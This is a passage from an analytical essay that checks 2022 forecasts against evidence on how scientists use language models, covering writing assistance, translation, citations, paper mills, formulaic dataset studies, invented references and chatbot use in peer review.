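Other fields had lower figures, at least until 2024. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, compared the vocabulary of about 1.1 million papers with samples of human and machine text. They estimated that by September 2024 models had substantially changed 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, 18% in electrical engineering, 8.9% in a group of Nature journals and 7.7% in mathematics. These are shares of sentences, so the share of papers in which a model changed anything should be higher. The estimates also depend on which model and instructions produced the machine samples. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two studies of this kind estimated 18% and 35% for computer science abstracts from almost the same months.

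Siler's *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026) found signs of language model use in 57% of articles from several large publishers in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. A paper discussed in telescoper's *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026) put the share above half for recent astronomy papers.

All these estimates depend on an assumption about how scientists would be writing now if language models didn't exist. The astronomers quoted by telescoper note that this "stopped being observable in November 2022". The assumption matters most when the marker words were already common. With one list, 83% of biomedical papers contained at least one marker word in 2022 and 95% did in 2025, from which Holzwarth and colleagues calculated that models had helped with 68% of papers. If 90% of papers would have contained a marker word without models' help, because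 scientists had picked up the words from one another, the estimate would fall to 50%.

Surveys suggest that the high estimates are roughly right. In mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley said they used language models for help with writing. That help could range from correcting grammar to writing a whole paper, and Andrew Gray of University College London has said that current detection tools can't tell the two apart. The forecast that scientists would use models to improve their English was right, but word counts don't show how much further most of them went.

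### Who uses them, and for which passages

Scientists in countries where English isn't the main language use the models most. The table shows the estimates by Holzwarth and colleagues for full papers, along with the share of papers that contained at least one marker word.

| First author's country | Marker words, 2022 | Marker words, 2025 | Estimated use of models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% |
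| China | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| Taiwan | 77% | 96% | 80% |
| India | 86% | 96% | 69% |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% |
| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% |
| United States | 93% | 97% | 39% |
| Australia | 91% | 95% | 31% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% |
| All mainly English-speaking countries | 92% | 96% | 37% |
| All other countries | 79% | 95% | 72% |

The figures for individual English-speaking countries are rough, with a standard error of 11 percentage points for Australia and 7 for the United Kingdom. The true gap may also be smaller than it looks. Kobak and colleagues suggested that native speakers might use models just as often but be better at spotting and deleting the models' more unusual word choices.

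Even so, Okerlund and colleagues were wrong about which scholars would benefit most. They thought models would be "particularly useful" to scholars from British Commonwealth countries, whose English might differ only slightly from the standard. Of the Commonwealth countries in the table, only India has a high rate, and it is still well below South Korea's. They seem to have assumed that models would help most with English that needed little correction, when the scientists who found English hardest had the most to gain.

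The group also thought that even researchers fluent in English "might" use models for generic passages, "including materials and methods, and parts of introductions and conclusions". It evidently expected them to, because in the next sentence it predicted the effects of "these uses".

Methods sections show the fewest signs of a model, though they were a reasonable guess because they are often formulaic. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues took random passages of 255 words from each. In December 2025 the estimate was 68% for discussion sections, 59% for introductions and 32% for methods. In computer science, Liang and colleagues also found more machine-modified text in abstracts, introductions and conclusions than in methods and experiments. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since a list of reagents and temperatures has few places for words like "crucial" or "notably". Another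 possible reason is that authors can copy a routine method from their own earlier papers but have to write a new discussion each time.

In a survey of 5,229 researchers in spring 2024, 28% had used a language model to edit a paper and 8% had used one to write a first draft. In another survey, of 816 researchers, 21% had used one to draft paragraphs from their ideas. Both surveys are too old to describe use in 2026, but they fit the forecast that researchers would use models to polish text first and to draft it later.

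### More papers, and less to learn from good prose

If models save time on writing, scientists who use them should produce more. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), using 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online before other experts review them) from three archives, dated from 2018 to June 2024. They treated an author as having adopted a language model from the first abstract that showed statistical signs of its use, then compared that author's output with that of similar authors who had not adopted one.

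The output of researchers who adopted language models rose by 36.2% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science and law). Kusumegi and colleagues used names and institutions to estimate who was a native English speaker. For authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, output rose by 43.0% on arXiv and by almost 90% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 23.7% to 46.2% across the three archives.

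These gains may be too large, because the study couldn't randomly assign authors to use models. Scientists who were about to write more anyway may have been keener to try one. Scientists also post more papers in busy periods, which gives the detection method more chances to label them adopters. Names are also a crude guide to a person's first language. But the extra benefit for authors in Asia is what one would expect if models mainly make it easier to write in a foreign language.

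The same study found that complex, polished prose, once a rough sign of careful work, was no longer one in papers that showed signs of language-model use. Okerlund and colleagues had not predicted this side effect. Kusumegi and colleagues measured complexity by word and sentence length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a stand-in for quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among preprints with no sign of language-model use, but with a worse chance among those with such signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

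Editors have therefore lost a quick way to judge papers just as they have more papers to read. The astrophysics journal editor telescoper blames much of the journal's increase in submissions on people who use models to produce plausible but flawed papers quickly. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on the reputation of the author or university, which would take away some of the benefit models had given outsiders.

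The Michigan group had also expected help with English to get some researchers more publications in top journals, which preprint counts can't measure. Kobak and colleagues found fewer signs of model use in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where they estimated a minimum of 7% for 2024, than in the journals of the open-access publishers MDPI and Frontiers, where the minimum was about 20%. Authors who use models may publish less often in the most selective journals, or they may edit their text more carefully before submitting to them.

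### Translation

Okerlund and colleagues expected scientists to try translating with language models, find the results full of errors and stop, but scientists have kept using them. Holzwarth and colleagues collected three surveys from early 2024 in which 8%, 18% and 40% of researchers said they used models for translation. The questions differed, which probably explains much of the spread, since "help with translation" covers more than translating a whole paper. In August 2026 Kobak told 王 that researchers who aren't native English speakers often use models to translate and to polish their grammar.

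Some journal editors now treat translation as a normal use of language models. *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship, peer review, and editorial processes*, an agreement among 53 editors of anaesthesia and pain journals or their delegates, lists it among the models' possible benefits.

None of this measures accuracy, so the opinion of critics is better evidence. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), four groups of scientists debated the subject. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argued against most scientific uses of language models, but accepted that the models may be adequate for machine translation. This concession is modest, but it is more favourable than the forecast by Okerlund and colleagues, who had doubted that models would translate well "even to and from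 English and Chinese".

The forecast by Okerlund and colleagues could still be right about languages with few digitised texts. They had good reason to single these languages out, because a model learns a language from examples. The 20 countries that Holzwarth and colleagues compared are the ones that publish the most biomedical papers, and their scientists mostly write in languages with plenty of text online. A high rate of use in South Korea, for example, doesn't show how well a model translates Quechua.

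The Michigan group was wrong about translation because it treated a fault of the 2022 models as permanent. Developers had trained those models mostly on English, but they can change the amount and mixture of training text. Elsewhere in the same report, the group made its pessimism about international science conditional on the training text staying as it was, but it attached no such condition to its sentence about translation.

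Its forecast about polishing English depended much less on the state of the technology. Scientists everywhere needed to publish in leading English-language journals before language models existed, and they still do, so the forecast required only a model that wrote better English than an author who struggled with the language. Translation into English also turned out to be close to polishing. Whether a Korean scientist starts with rough English or with Korean, the goal is good English, the language the models handled best.

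### English as the language of science

Okerlund and colleagues predicted that greater use of language models by scientists would "reinforce English as the lingua franca of science". *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that more than 80% of indexed scientific journals publish in English. Judging the forecast would require the same figure for several years before and after 2022, and a way to separate the models' effect from the long-term trend.

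It isn't obvious whether language models should lead scientists to publish more or less in English. Scientists have less reason to publish in their own language if writing in English becomes easier, but less reason to publish in English if reading foreign languages becomes easier. They may also be using models to write in languages other than English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies the excess-word approach to Korean journals.

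The group also forecast that models would strengthen "Anglo-American dominance in science while also helping Chinese scientists". The part about Chinese scientists fits the evidence, since Chinese authors use the models widely and output rose considerably among authors in Asia. The part about Anglo-American dominance looks doubtful, because Kusumegi and colleagues expect the share of papers from countries where English isn't the native language to grow. English could therefore become more important in science even as Britain and the United States become less important.

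Scientific English seems to be becoming more uniform. In 2022, papers from mainly English-speaking countries were much more likely than others to contain the marker words. By 2025 the two groups were almost level, at 96% and 95%. This removes a disadvantage for many authors, but it also means that scientists around the world increasingly share a style they learned from a few companies' products.

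### Authorship and disclosure

The forecast that such uses would "trigger questions about rightful authorship" came true soon after ChatGPT's release, when, as *Delving Into PubMed Records* recounts, several papers listed it as an author. In 2023 the International Conference on Machine Learning banned machine-written text from submissions unless it was part of an experiment, and the journal *Science* prohibited it too. *Science* later allowed authors to use AI for writing if they declared it, and other major publishers adopted similar rules.

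In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI of 2026, combined with other tools, would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematics. In 2025, Binz and colleagues described a general consensus that a language model can't be an author, because nobody can hold it accountable for the work. A model could therefore be as capable as Tao predicted and still not meet journals' standard for authorship.

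Scientists still disagree about how much of the writing a model should do. One of the groups in the debate organised by Binz and colleagues compared models to research assistants and thought existing rules were enough. GPT-4 wrote the first draft of that group's contribution from meeting notes. Bender, Bergstrom and West replied that writing is part of how scientists work out their ideas, so scientists who hand over the writing also hand over some of the thinking. The anaesthesia editors took a position in between. They would let models help with limited tasks if authors disclose the help and check the output, but would not let models generate data, references, conclusions or whole manuscripts.

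Okerlund and colleagues wrote that scholars and publishers would "likely have to develop conventions" for documenting the use of models. Such conventions now exist, but many authors ignore them. Abrishami, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge a language model. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that the share of biomedical papers written with one is several times higher. Because the two figures cover different sets of papers, the gap between them only roughly indicates how many authors don't disclose their use. In one study of astronomy papers, only a tiny fraction of those with signs of model use declared it. telescoper says that, in his experience as an editor, even authors who declare their use understate how much they used a model.

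Authors may fail to disclose their use of language models partly because the rules treat minor and major uses alike. An author who had a model fix some commas may not think it worth mentioning and may fear that readers will suspect much more, while one who had it write the whole discussion section has a stronger motive to keep quiet. Journals can't use word counts to distinguish between these two papers, so they have little chance of enforcing the rule.

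### Citations

Okerlund and colleagues expected language models "to reduce citations overall". They thought scientists would ask a model what was known about a subject, treat its answer as general knowledge and cite nobody. They considered this more likely than models providing their sources, because the models of 2022 could not do so.

This was the same mistake as with translation. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which combined GPT-4 with web search, and scientific tools such as OpenScholar now base their answers on passages they can cite. This weakens the main reason for expecting fewer citations. Citations may still have fallen, but Kusumegi and colleagues didn't test this, because they studied the kinds of work that authors cite rather than the length of their reference lists. Models can also add references that don't exist, which would make a simple count misleading.

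The group also expected that if models did learn to cite, they would "privilege highly cited articles", which would leave out a field's most novel work and its less established scientists. Kusumegi and colleagues tested something close to this with records of 246 million visits to papers on arXiv. They compared visitors from Bing with visitors from Google, before and after Bing Chat appeared. Afterwards, Bing's users opened books 26.3% more often than the comparison predicted. The papers they opened were also slightly newer and had fewer citations.

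Authors' reference lists also shifted slightly away from famous papers, rather than towards them as forecast. After adopting a language model, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, though the increase was not statistically significant on SSRN. The works they cited were about four and a half months younger on average and had 2.3% less citation impact. These differences are small, and the evidence comes from an early search tool and from authors who chose to use models.

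A study in *Nature* points to a different kind of narrowing. AI tools expand what individual scientists can do but contract the range of subjects that science as a whole focuses on, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. The study covers AI tools in general, including those for analysing data. Scientists could crowd into the same few subjects and still cite less famous papers within them, so both results can be true. Liang and colleagues found a hint of crowding in computer science, where abstracts that closely resembled another paper's had a higher share of machine-modified sentences (23.0%) than more distinctive ones (18.7%). This may be because authors in crowded areas were in more of a hurry, but a comparison with papers from 2022 gave suggestive evidence that using models made the papers more alike.

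### Summaries

Okerlund and colleagues expected patients and other curious people to get plain-language summaries of research from language models, and they welcomed that. But they thought the summaries would "flatten important nuance, caveats, error rates, and uncertainties". They compared this with journalism that reports a result in mice as if a treatment for people were close. In the *Nature* interview republished in Scientific American, Parthasarathy added that readers might not notice what was missing, because fluent text seems objective.

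An early product, Meta's Galactica, supported their doubts. Released in 2022, the model was trained on scientific writing and promoted for summarising papers, among other things. Meta took it offline after three days because researchers found that it made things up. But inventing facts is a different and worse fault than leaving out caveats.

Evidence on ChatGPT comes closer to the trade-off the Michigan group feared. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes a comparison in which medical abstracts written by ChatGPT were easier to read than the originals but worse in overall quality. But an abstract can be worse because it is vague, incomplete or wrong, not only because it is too confident, so the comparison doesn't show whether the forecast was right. A direct test would list the limits stated in each paper, such as a small sample or a result found only in animals,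 and count how many appear in the summary. It would also need human-written summaries for comparison, since journalists and scientists leave out caveats too.

Lost caveats matter less if readers check the model's answers. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who all work at OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to ask for clarification or a correction. They may have checked some of the other answers against the paper itself, which the messages wouldn't show. Checking the paper would be much harder for the patients Okerlund and colleagues had in mind, many of whom ask for a summary because they can't follow the original.

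## Forecasts of fake papers, formulaic studies and invented references

A language model that helps a scientist write a paper faster can also write one for someone who has done no research. In April 2022, Parthasarathy forecast that some people would generate "fake or near-fake papers" if it was easy and helped their careers, but the forecast was too vague to score. In the same Scientific American interview, Parthasarathy said that most scientists want to belong to a scientific community and might still agree on rules and norms for using the models.

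That can't be scored either, because it is only a claim that agreement was possible. A more useful test is whether language models have made fake and worthless papers noticeably more common than they would otherwise be.

The Michigan report, published the day before, was more specific. Okerlund and colleagues noted that scientists could already use algorithms to find correlations in huge datasets instead of starting with a hypothesis. They thought language models would extend this to large amounts of text, such as social media posts. Because academics are under pressure to publish, they wrote, "we expect the proliferation of articles identifying data correlations". Unless statistical methods changed, they added, this could also lead to more spurious results that can't be reproduced.

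### Galactica

Seven months later, Meta and its critics saw the company's science model, Galactica, very differently. Meta said the model could write its own scientific papers with relevant references and formulas, Silicon Republic reported. The company opened a public demonstration on 15 November 2022, according to *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022).

Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned that Meta's Galactica could produce papers that seemed authoritative but were factually absurd, according to *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*. Morris (2023), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Potential for Generative AI in their Fields*, later recorded that users found Galactica invented scientific citations and wrote offensive pseudo-scientific abstracts. It also returned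 nothing for some legitimate subjects, including AIDS and racism, according to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it’s broken and terrible*.

Meta took down its demonstration of Galactica within three days. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, compared Galactica to a driving assistant and expected authors to use it to help them write real articles with new and interesting science.

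Both sides were partly right. Scientists later wrote real papers with the help of language models, though there is no sign that many used Galactica. Invented citations also reached published papers. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much harm a fluent but unreliable model would do, and neither gave an estimate that anyone could check later. Withdrawing the demonstration didn't settle the matter, because Meta still let researchers use the models and OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

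Early in 2023, Morris interviewed 20 scientists who worked at least part-time for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their worries included "publication spam" and fake data. ChatGPT was already available, so these fears deserve less credit as forecasts than the Michigan group's.

### Organised fraud before ChatGPT

Selling fake papers was already an industry. Paper mills are businesses that produce and sell fraudulent or near-worthless scientific papers, and investigators first reported on them in the 2010s, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). A mill probably starts from a template of ready-made sentences and changes the scientific terms for each paper. It may add invented data or reused images, then sell authorship to people who have never worked together. After buying the publisher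 Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles and closed 19 journals within two years.

Mills also need journals that will accept their papers. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied how mills find them. They identified 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* with suspicious patterns of acceptances or submissions. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. The researchers also followed a company, ARDA, that guaranteed publication in a changing list of journals. One of these, a journal about HIV/AIDS care, had published an article on roasting hazelnuts. When the database Scopus dropped some of the journals, ARDA replaced them with others.

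The study found that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific articles doubled every 15 years. Richardson and colleagues extended these trends from 2020 to 2030, so the growth they measured came before ChatGPT. At that rate, the number of suspected paper-mill articles would grow about tenfold in five years, so someone could have predicted the increase from 2020 to 2025 without knowing about language models. Only growth beyond that would be evidence that language models had added to the problem, and the study didn't measure any.

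The fraud they documented also mostly relied on older methods. Of the 2,213 articles they traced that shared images with one another, only 2.3% dated from 2022 or later. Some newer articles may be missing because sleuths need time to find duplicates, but the earlier ones show that paper mills could operate on a large scale without language models.

The growth rate is uncertain. Richardson and colleagues could count only articles that somebody had already reported, and more people have been looking for fraud in recent years, so part of the rise could reflect better detection. Experts also believe that most paper-mill products remain undiscovered. Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected articles.

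Scancar and colleagues tried to avoid relying on reports by training a program on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles. They used it to screen 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 9.87% of them, and the share rose considerably over the period.

The tenth of cancer papers that the program flagged may include many honest ones. The program was right 91% of the time on a test with equal numbers of suspected and presumably honest papers, but honest papers are far more common in the literature. If it correctly flagged 87% of fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, which is consistent with that accuracy, nearly half of its flags would be mistakes. It also looks for the wording of older paper-mill articles, so it could miss papers that a mill has a language model write from scratch.

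### Formulaic studies of an American health survey

The best test of the Michigan group's forecast comes from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). It studies Americans' health through interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and aims to recruit about 10,000 people every two years. Its latest edition has more than 700 variables, and anyone can download the data, so a dishonest or careless researcher doesn't need to invent data. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* explains that a group can correlate hundreds of variables with one another, look for statistically significant results and benefit from the survey's good reputation.

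In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each linked a single factor in the survey to a single health condition.

| Year of publication | Single-factor papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020 | 25 in total |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

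The number tripled in 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year, so it can't have started the rise. Growth didn't clearly speed up afterwards either. The number rose 2.5-fold in 2023 and was on course to triple in 2024. ChatGPT may have helped sustain the growth, but these counts alone can't show that.

There are other possible causes. Free software packages can download the survey data and prepare them for analysis, and most of the papers used the same statistical method. Only 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a main author at a Chinese institution, compared with 292 of the 316 published since. Suchak and colleagues suggested that incentives in China might explain this change, or that a small number of groups had learned to produce such papers in bulk. They did not claim that any individual paper came from a mill, and they did not test the papers for machine-written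 text.

Their search was deliberately narrow and required certain words in the title, so it probably missed many similar papers. A simple search for the survey's name found 4,926 papers from 2023 and 7,876 from 2024, though many of those will be sound research.

The design is a problem even when the data are real. Depression, for example, has many causes that affect one another. A paper that considers only one of them, adjusting for basics such as age and smoking, can mistake a sign of general poor health for a specific cause. Some authors also used only part of the available data without explaining why. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, ten left out years they could have included. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020.

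### Why many tests produce false findings

When researchers test whether two things are related, they usually call the result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong if the two things are unrelated. One test of an unrelated pair therefore has a 5% chance of producing a false finding, and *m* such tests produce 0.05 × *m* false findings on average.

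*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) lists 217 possible causes and 162 outcomes that papers based on the survey might study, which makes 35,154 pairs. If none of the pairs were related, about 1,758 would still look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

Some pairs really are related, of course. Let *r* be the share that are, and *d* the chance that a study detects a real relationship. The share of significant findings that are false is then

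0.05(1 − *r*) / [0.05(1 − *r*) + *dr*]

If 5% of the pairs are related and studies detect 80% of those, 54% of the significant findings are false, even if every paper reports its calculation correctly.

Choosing among different years of data makes this worse. A researcher who can try five independent samples has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result for an unrelated pair. Overlapping years aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

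A team that tests many pairs can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each. Authors who publish one pair at a time don't make that correction, so Suchak and colleagues did it for them, using the 28 papers on depression. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that survive. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with

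0.05 × *i* / [28 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28)]

The denominator is about 110. The method finds the last position at which the p-value is no larger than its limit, and keeps every result up to that point. Inflammatory bowel disease ranked 13th, with a p-value of 0.002, below its limit of 0.0059. Muscle mass and a measure of waist size came next, tied at 0.008, which is above even the higher limit of 0.0068 for 15th place. The method kept only 13 of the 28 findings.

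The 15 findings that failed may still be true, but the evidence for them is weaker than their authors suggested. The 13 that passed could also be false, because the calculation includes only published findings. If researchers also tested other factors and didn't report the unsuccessful results, the limits should have been stricter.

The link between vitamin D and depression failed the correction. According to Maupin and colleagues, another analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. Three papers that reported the link from a single-factor analysis had 30 citations between them, while the more careful study had two.

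The forecast that papers reporting correlations would multiply was partly right. They did multiply, plausibly because of the pressure to publish. But Okerlund and colleagues mainly had in mind language models finding patterns in text, whereas these authors used ordinary statistical software to correlate numbers from a survey. The warning about spurious results can't be scored because it was worded only as "could", and nobody has repeated all these studies with new data. It was still right about the weakness, because authors ran more tests without changing their statistical methods.

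### The problem spreads to other datasets

Later research found similar growth beyond a single survey. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers that used any of 36 health and biomedical datasets, then compared the totals for 2023 to 2025 with a projection from the previous nine years. Papers using the nine datasets that stood out rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than projected.

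Titles also became more alike. In 2022 the word "trends" appeared in the titles of 20% of papers using CDC WONDER, a collection of American public health statistics. By 2025 it appeared in 69%, and there were more than 17 times as many papers. Authors at Chinese institutions accounted for much of the overall growth, but papers using TriNetX, a collection of patient records, came mostly from the United States, often from medical schools.

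Language models seem to explain at most part of this growth. Scientists in every field can use them, yet the number of papers using a typical dataset on the list rose only 1.2-fold, less than the 1.4-fold rise in genomics papers, the researchers' comparison group. The rapid growth also began at different times across the nine datasets. Papers using the health survey rose above their earlier trend in 2023, followed by those using a database of drug side effects in 2024, while papers using CDC WONDER and TriNetX grew fastest in 2025. This looks more like people applying a successful formula to one dataset after another, perhaps using a language model to write faster.

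Spick and colleagues could not distinguish paper mills from individuals who used AI on their own. Some of the growth may be legitimate, because datasets such as UK Biobank, a large British health study, have released new material. The figure of 11,577 is therefore an estimate of unexpected papers, an unknown number of which are fake or useless.

Maupin and colleagues looked for a narrower kind of waste, papers that repeat a published analysis. Among papers based on the American health survey, they found 411 that examined the same cause and outcome in the same national population as another paper. The number of these repeats rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. In a single year, six papers reported the same link between chronic kidney disease and a score for diet and lifestyle.

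The researchers also tested how easy it would be to make more. They used language models to rewrite published papers in different words, then changed the numbers to suit a slightly different group of people. Each of the three fakes took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker matched no more than 5% of the text in any of them to a single source, which is below the level that would normally worry an editor. Parthasarathy's condition, "if it is easy", was therefore met by 2025. The experiment doesn't show how many of the 411 authors had done the same thing, and some may not have known about the earlier papers.

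### Invented references

A language model writes a reference as it writes any other text, by choosing likely words. References follow a strict pattern, so a model can combine real researchers, a plausible title and a well-known journal into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Researchers call these hallucinated references. They are better evidence of machine writing than a formulaic title, because a person who copies a reference rarely gets every author wrong.

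Invented references have passed peer review at leading conferences. The detection company GPTZero checked 4,841 of the papers that NeurIPS, a major AI conference, accepted in 2025. It found 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those it checked, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Between three and five experts had reviewed each paper. GPTZero sells tools for finding such errors, which gives it a reason to publicise them, but its staff also checked each reference the software flagged.

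In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. The problem is smaller but also growing in computing education research. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all recent. At the field's SIGCSE conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 gave a real paper's correct title and conference but listed entirely the wrong authors, all prominent in the field.

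These figures are probably too low, since the researchers in computing education counted only references they could prove were false. But a paper with invented references can still report real research. Its author may have done the experiment and then let a model fill in the bibliography, which is careless rather than fraudulent.

The Michigan report discussed citations at length but didn't predict this problem. Okerlund and colleagues expected scientists to stop citing sources for what a model told them, and overlooked the possibility that the model would make up sources. Galactica's users discovered the problem a few months later by trying the model. Okerlund and colleagues would have found it earlier if they had asked GPT-3 for a list of references. Forecasts based on historical analogies can miss such problems when forecasters don't also test the technology.

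### How archives and journals responded

In October 2025 the preprint archive arXiv announced that it would accept review articles and position papers in computer science only if a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It explained that language models had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. The rule does not cover papers that claim a new result, however trivial, so it would not stop a formulaic study of a dataset.

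Publishers have concentrated on those studies, and some now discourage or restrict papers based on open health datasets. The *Journal of Global Health* introduced requirements for such papers in *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*. The head of publication ethics at PLOS, which publishes *PLOS ONE*, said in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) that the publisher now screens authors and editors as well as papers. PLOS began strengthening its checks before ChatGPT was released, in response to paper mills.

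Suchak and colleagues recommended that editors reject more of these papers without sending them to reviewers, and offered a standard rejection letter. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) also proposed steps for journals, after similar manuscripts had reportedly overwhelmed some journals. Such measures can work at one journal and still fail overall, because authors can submit elsewhere. Maupin and colleagues thought that publishers' restrictions may have diverted poor papers rather than reduced their number.

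Another proposal is to make researchers apply for access to the data and say in advance what they plan to test, which would make it harder to search thousands of pairs and report only the successes. An application form alone may not be enough, because five of the nine datasets that Spick and colleagues singled out already required an application, credentials or an institutional licence, although two of those five also offered some genetic data openly. Stricter controls would also hinder honest researchers, especially those without a well-known institution behind them.

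## Forecasts that language models would enter peer review

In peer review, other specialists assess a paper or grant application before a journal or funder accepts it. Reviewers are usually unpaid, and editors spend a lot of time looking for them. In 2022 Okerlund and colleagues expected this shortage of reviewers to lead publishers, funding agencies and patent offices to consider using language models.

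They thought editors might first ask a model to name experts on a subject. They also expected editors to train models to check particular parts of a paper, such as its methods. If models went on to write whole reviews, they would probably be slow to recognise new ideas because they learn from old texts. They predicted that scientists would distrust a system that publishers built to replace reviewers, and that the public would question results that machines had evaluated.

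### Ethics boards, school tests and patent examiners

The Michigan group based these forecasts on earlier attempts to standardise judgement. Critics had repeatedly accused American research ethics boards of turning ethical questions into legal hurdles. Schoolteachers had changed their lessons to suit standardised tests. The group thought that models trained to look for fixed elements in a paper could make standards inflexible in the same way, and that scientists would change how they worked to meet those standards.

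Okerlund and colleagues based their forecast about distrust partly on the history of the US Patent Office. In 1836 Congress required the office to replace its clerks with examiners trained in science and engineering. The new examiners applied scientific standards of novelty and judged that very few applications deserved a patent. Patent agents and lawyers protested that this would ruin the young American economy, and the office got the examiners to lower their standards. Okerlund and colleagues concluded that professions respond badly to evaluation imposed from outside, and that powerful professions tend to defeat it. To predict the public's reaction, they drew on recalls of prescription drugs, which had made people distrust the regulator and hesitate over vaccines.

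In most of these cases an institution imposed a system on people who had to accept it. Language models mostly entered peer review through reviewers who pasted papers into chatbots without telling anyone, and none of these cases resembles that.

### Reviewers moved before publishers

The first large estimates came from computer science, where conferences review full papers and count for as much as journals. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at several conferences. They found no significant sign of ChatGPT in reviews for the Nature group of journals.

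Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, followed two venues for longer: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the journal *Nature Communications*. They trained a detector on human-written and machine-written reviews of papers from 2021, then applied it to later reviews from both venues.

| Reviews classified as machine-written | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
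|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 0.1% | 0% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| *Nature Communications* | 0% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 12.3% |

ICLR reviewers write their reviews in the autumn before each conference, so the reviewers for 2024 were the first who could have used ChatGPT. The detector was trained on the output of only one model and classified each review as either human-written or machine-written, so it probably missed many reviews that people wrote themselves and then polished with a model.

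*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram's software classified 15,899 of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21%, as fully machine-written. According to Pangram, the software wrongly flagged only about one in 1,000 reviews from 2022, so false alarms can explain very little of the 21%.

Surveys show the same growth. In a survey by the physics publisher IOP Publishing (2025), 32% of respondents had used generative AI when reviewing papers, compared with 12% in a Wiley survey a year earlier. The publisher Frontiers put the figure at 53% in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025). The samples differ, so the exact rate is uncertain.

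Many of these reviewers were breaking rules. The clearest evidence comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which divided its reviewers between two policies. One banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed participants anonymously afterwards. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. About 7% of those eligible completed the survey, and the organisers had excluded from it the reviewers they had already caught.

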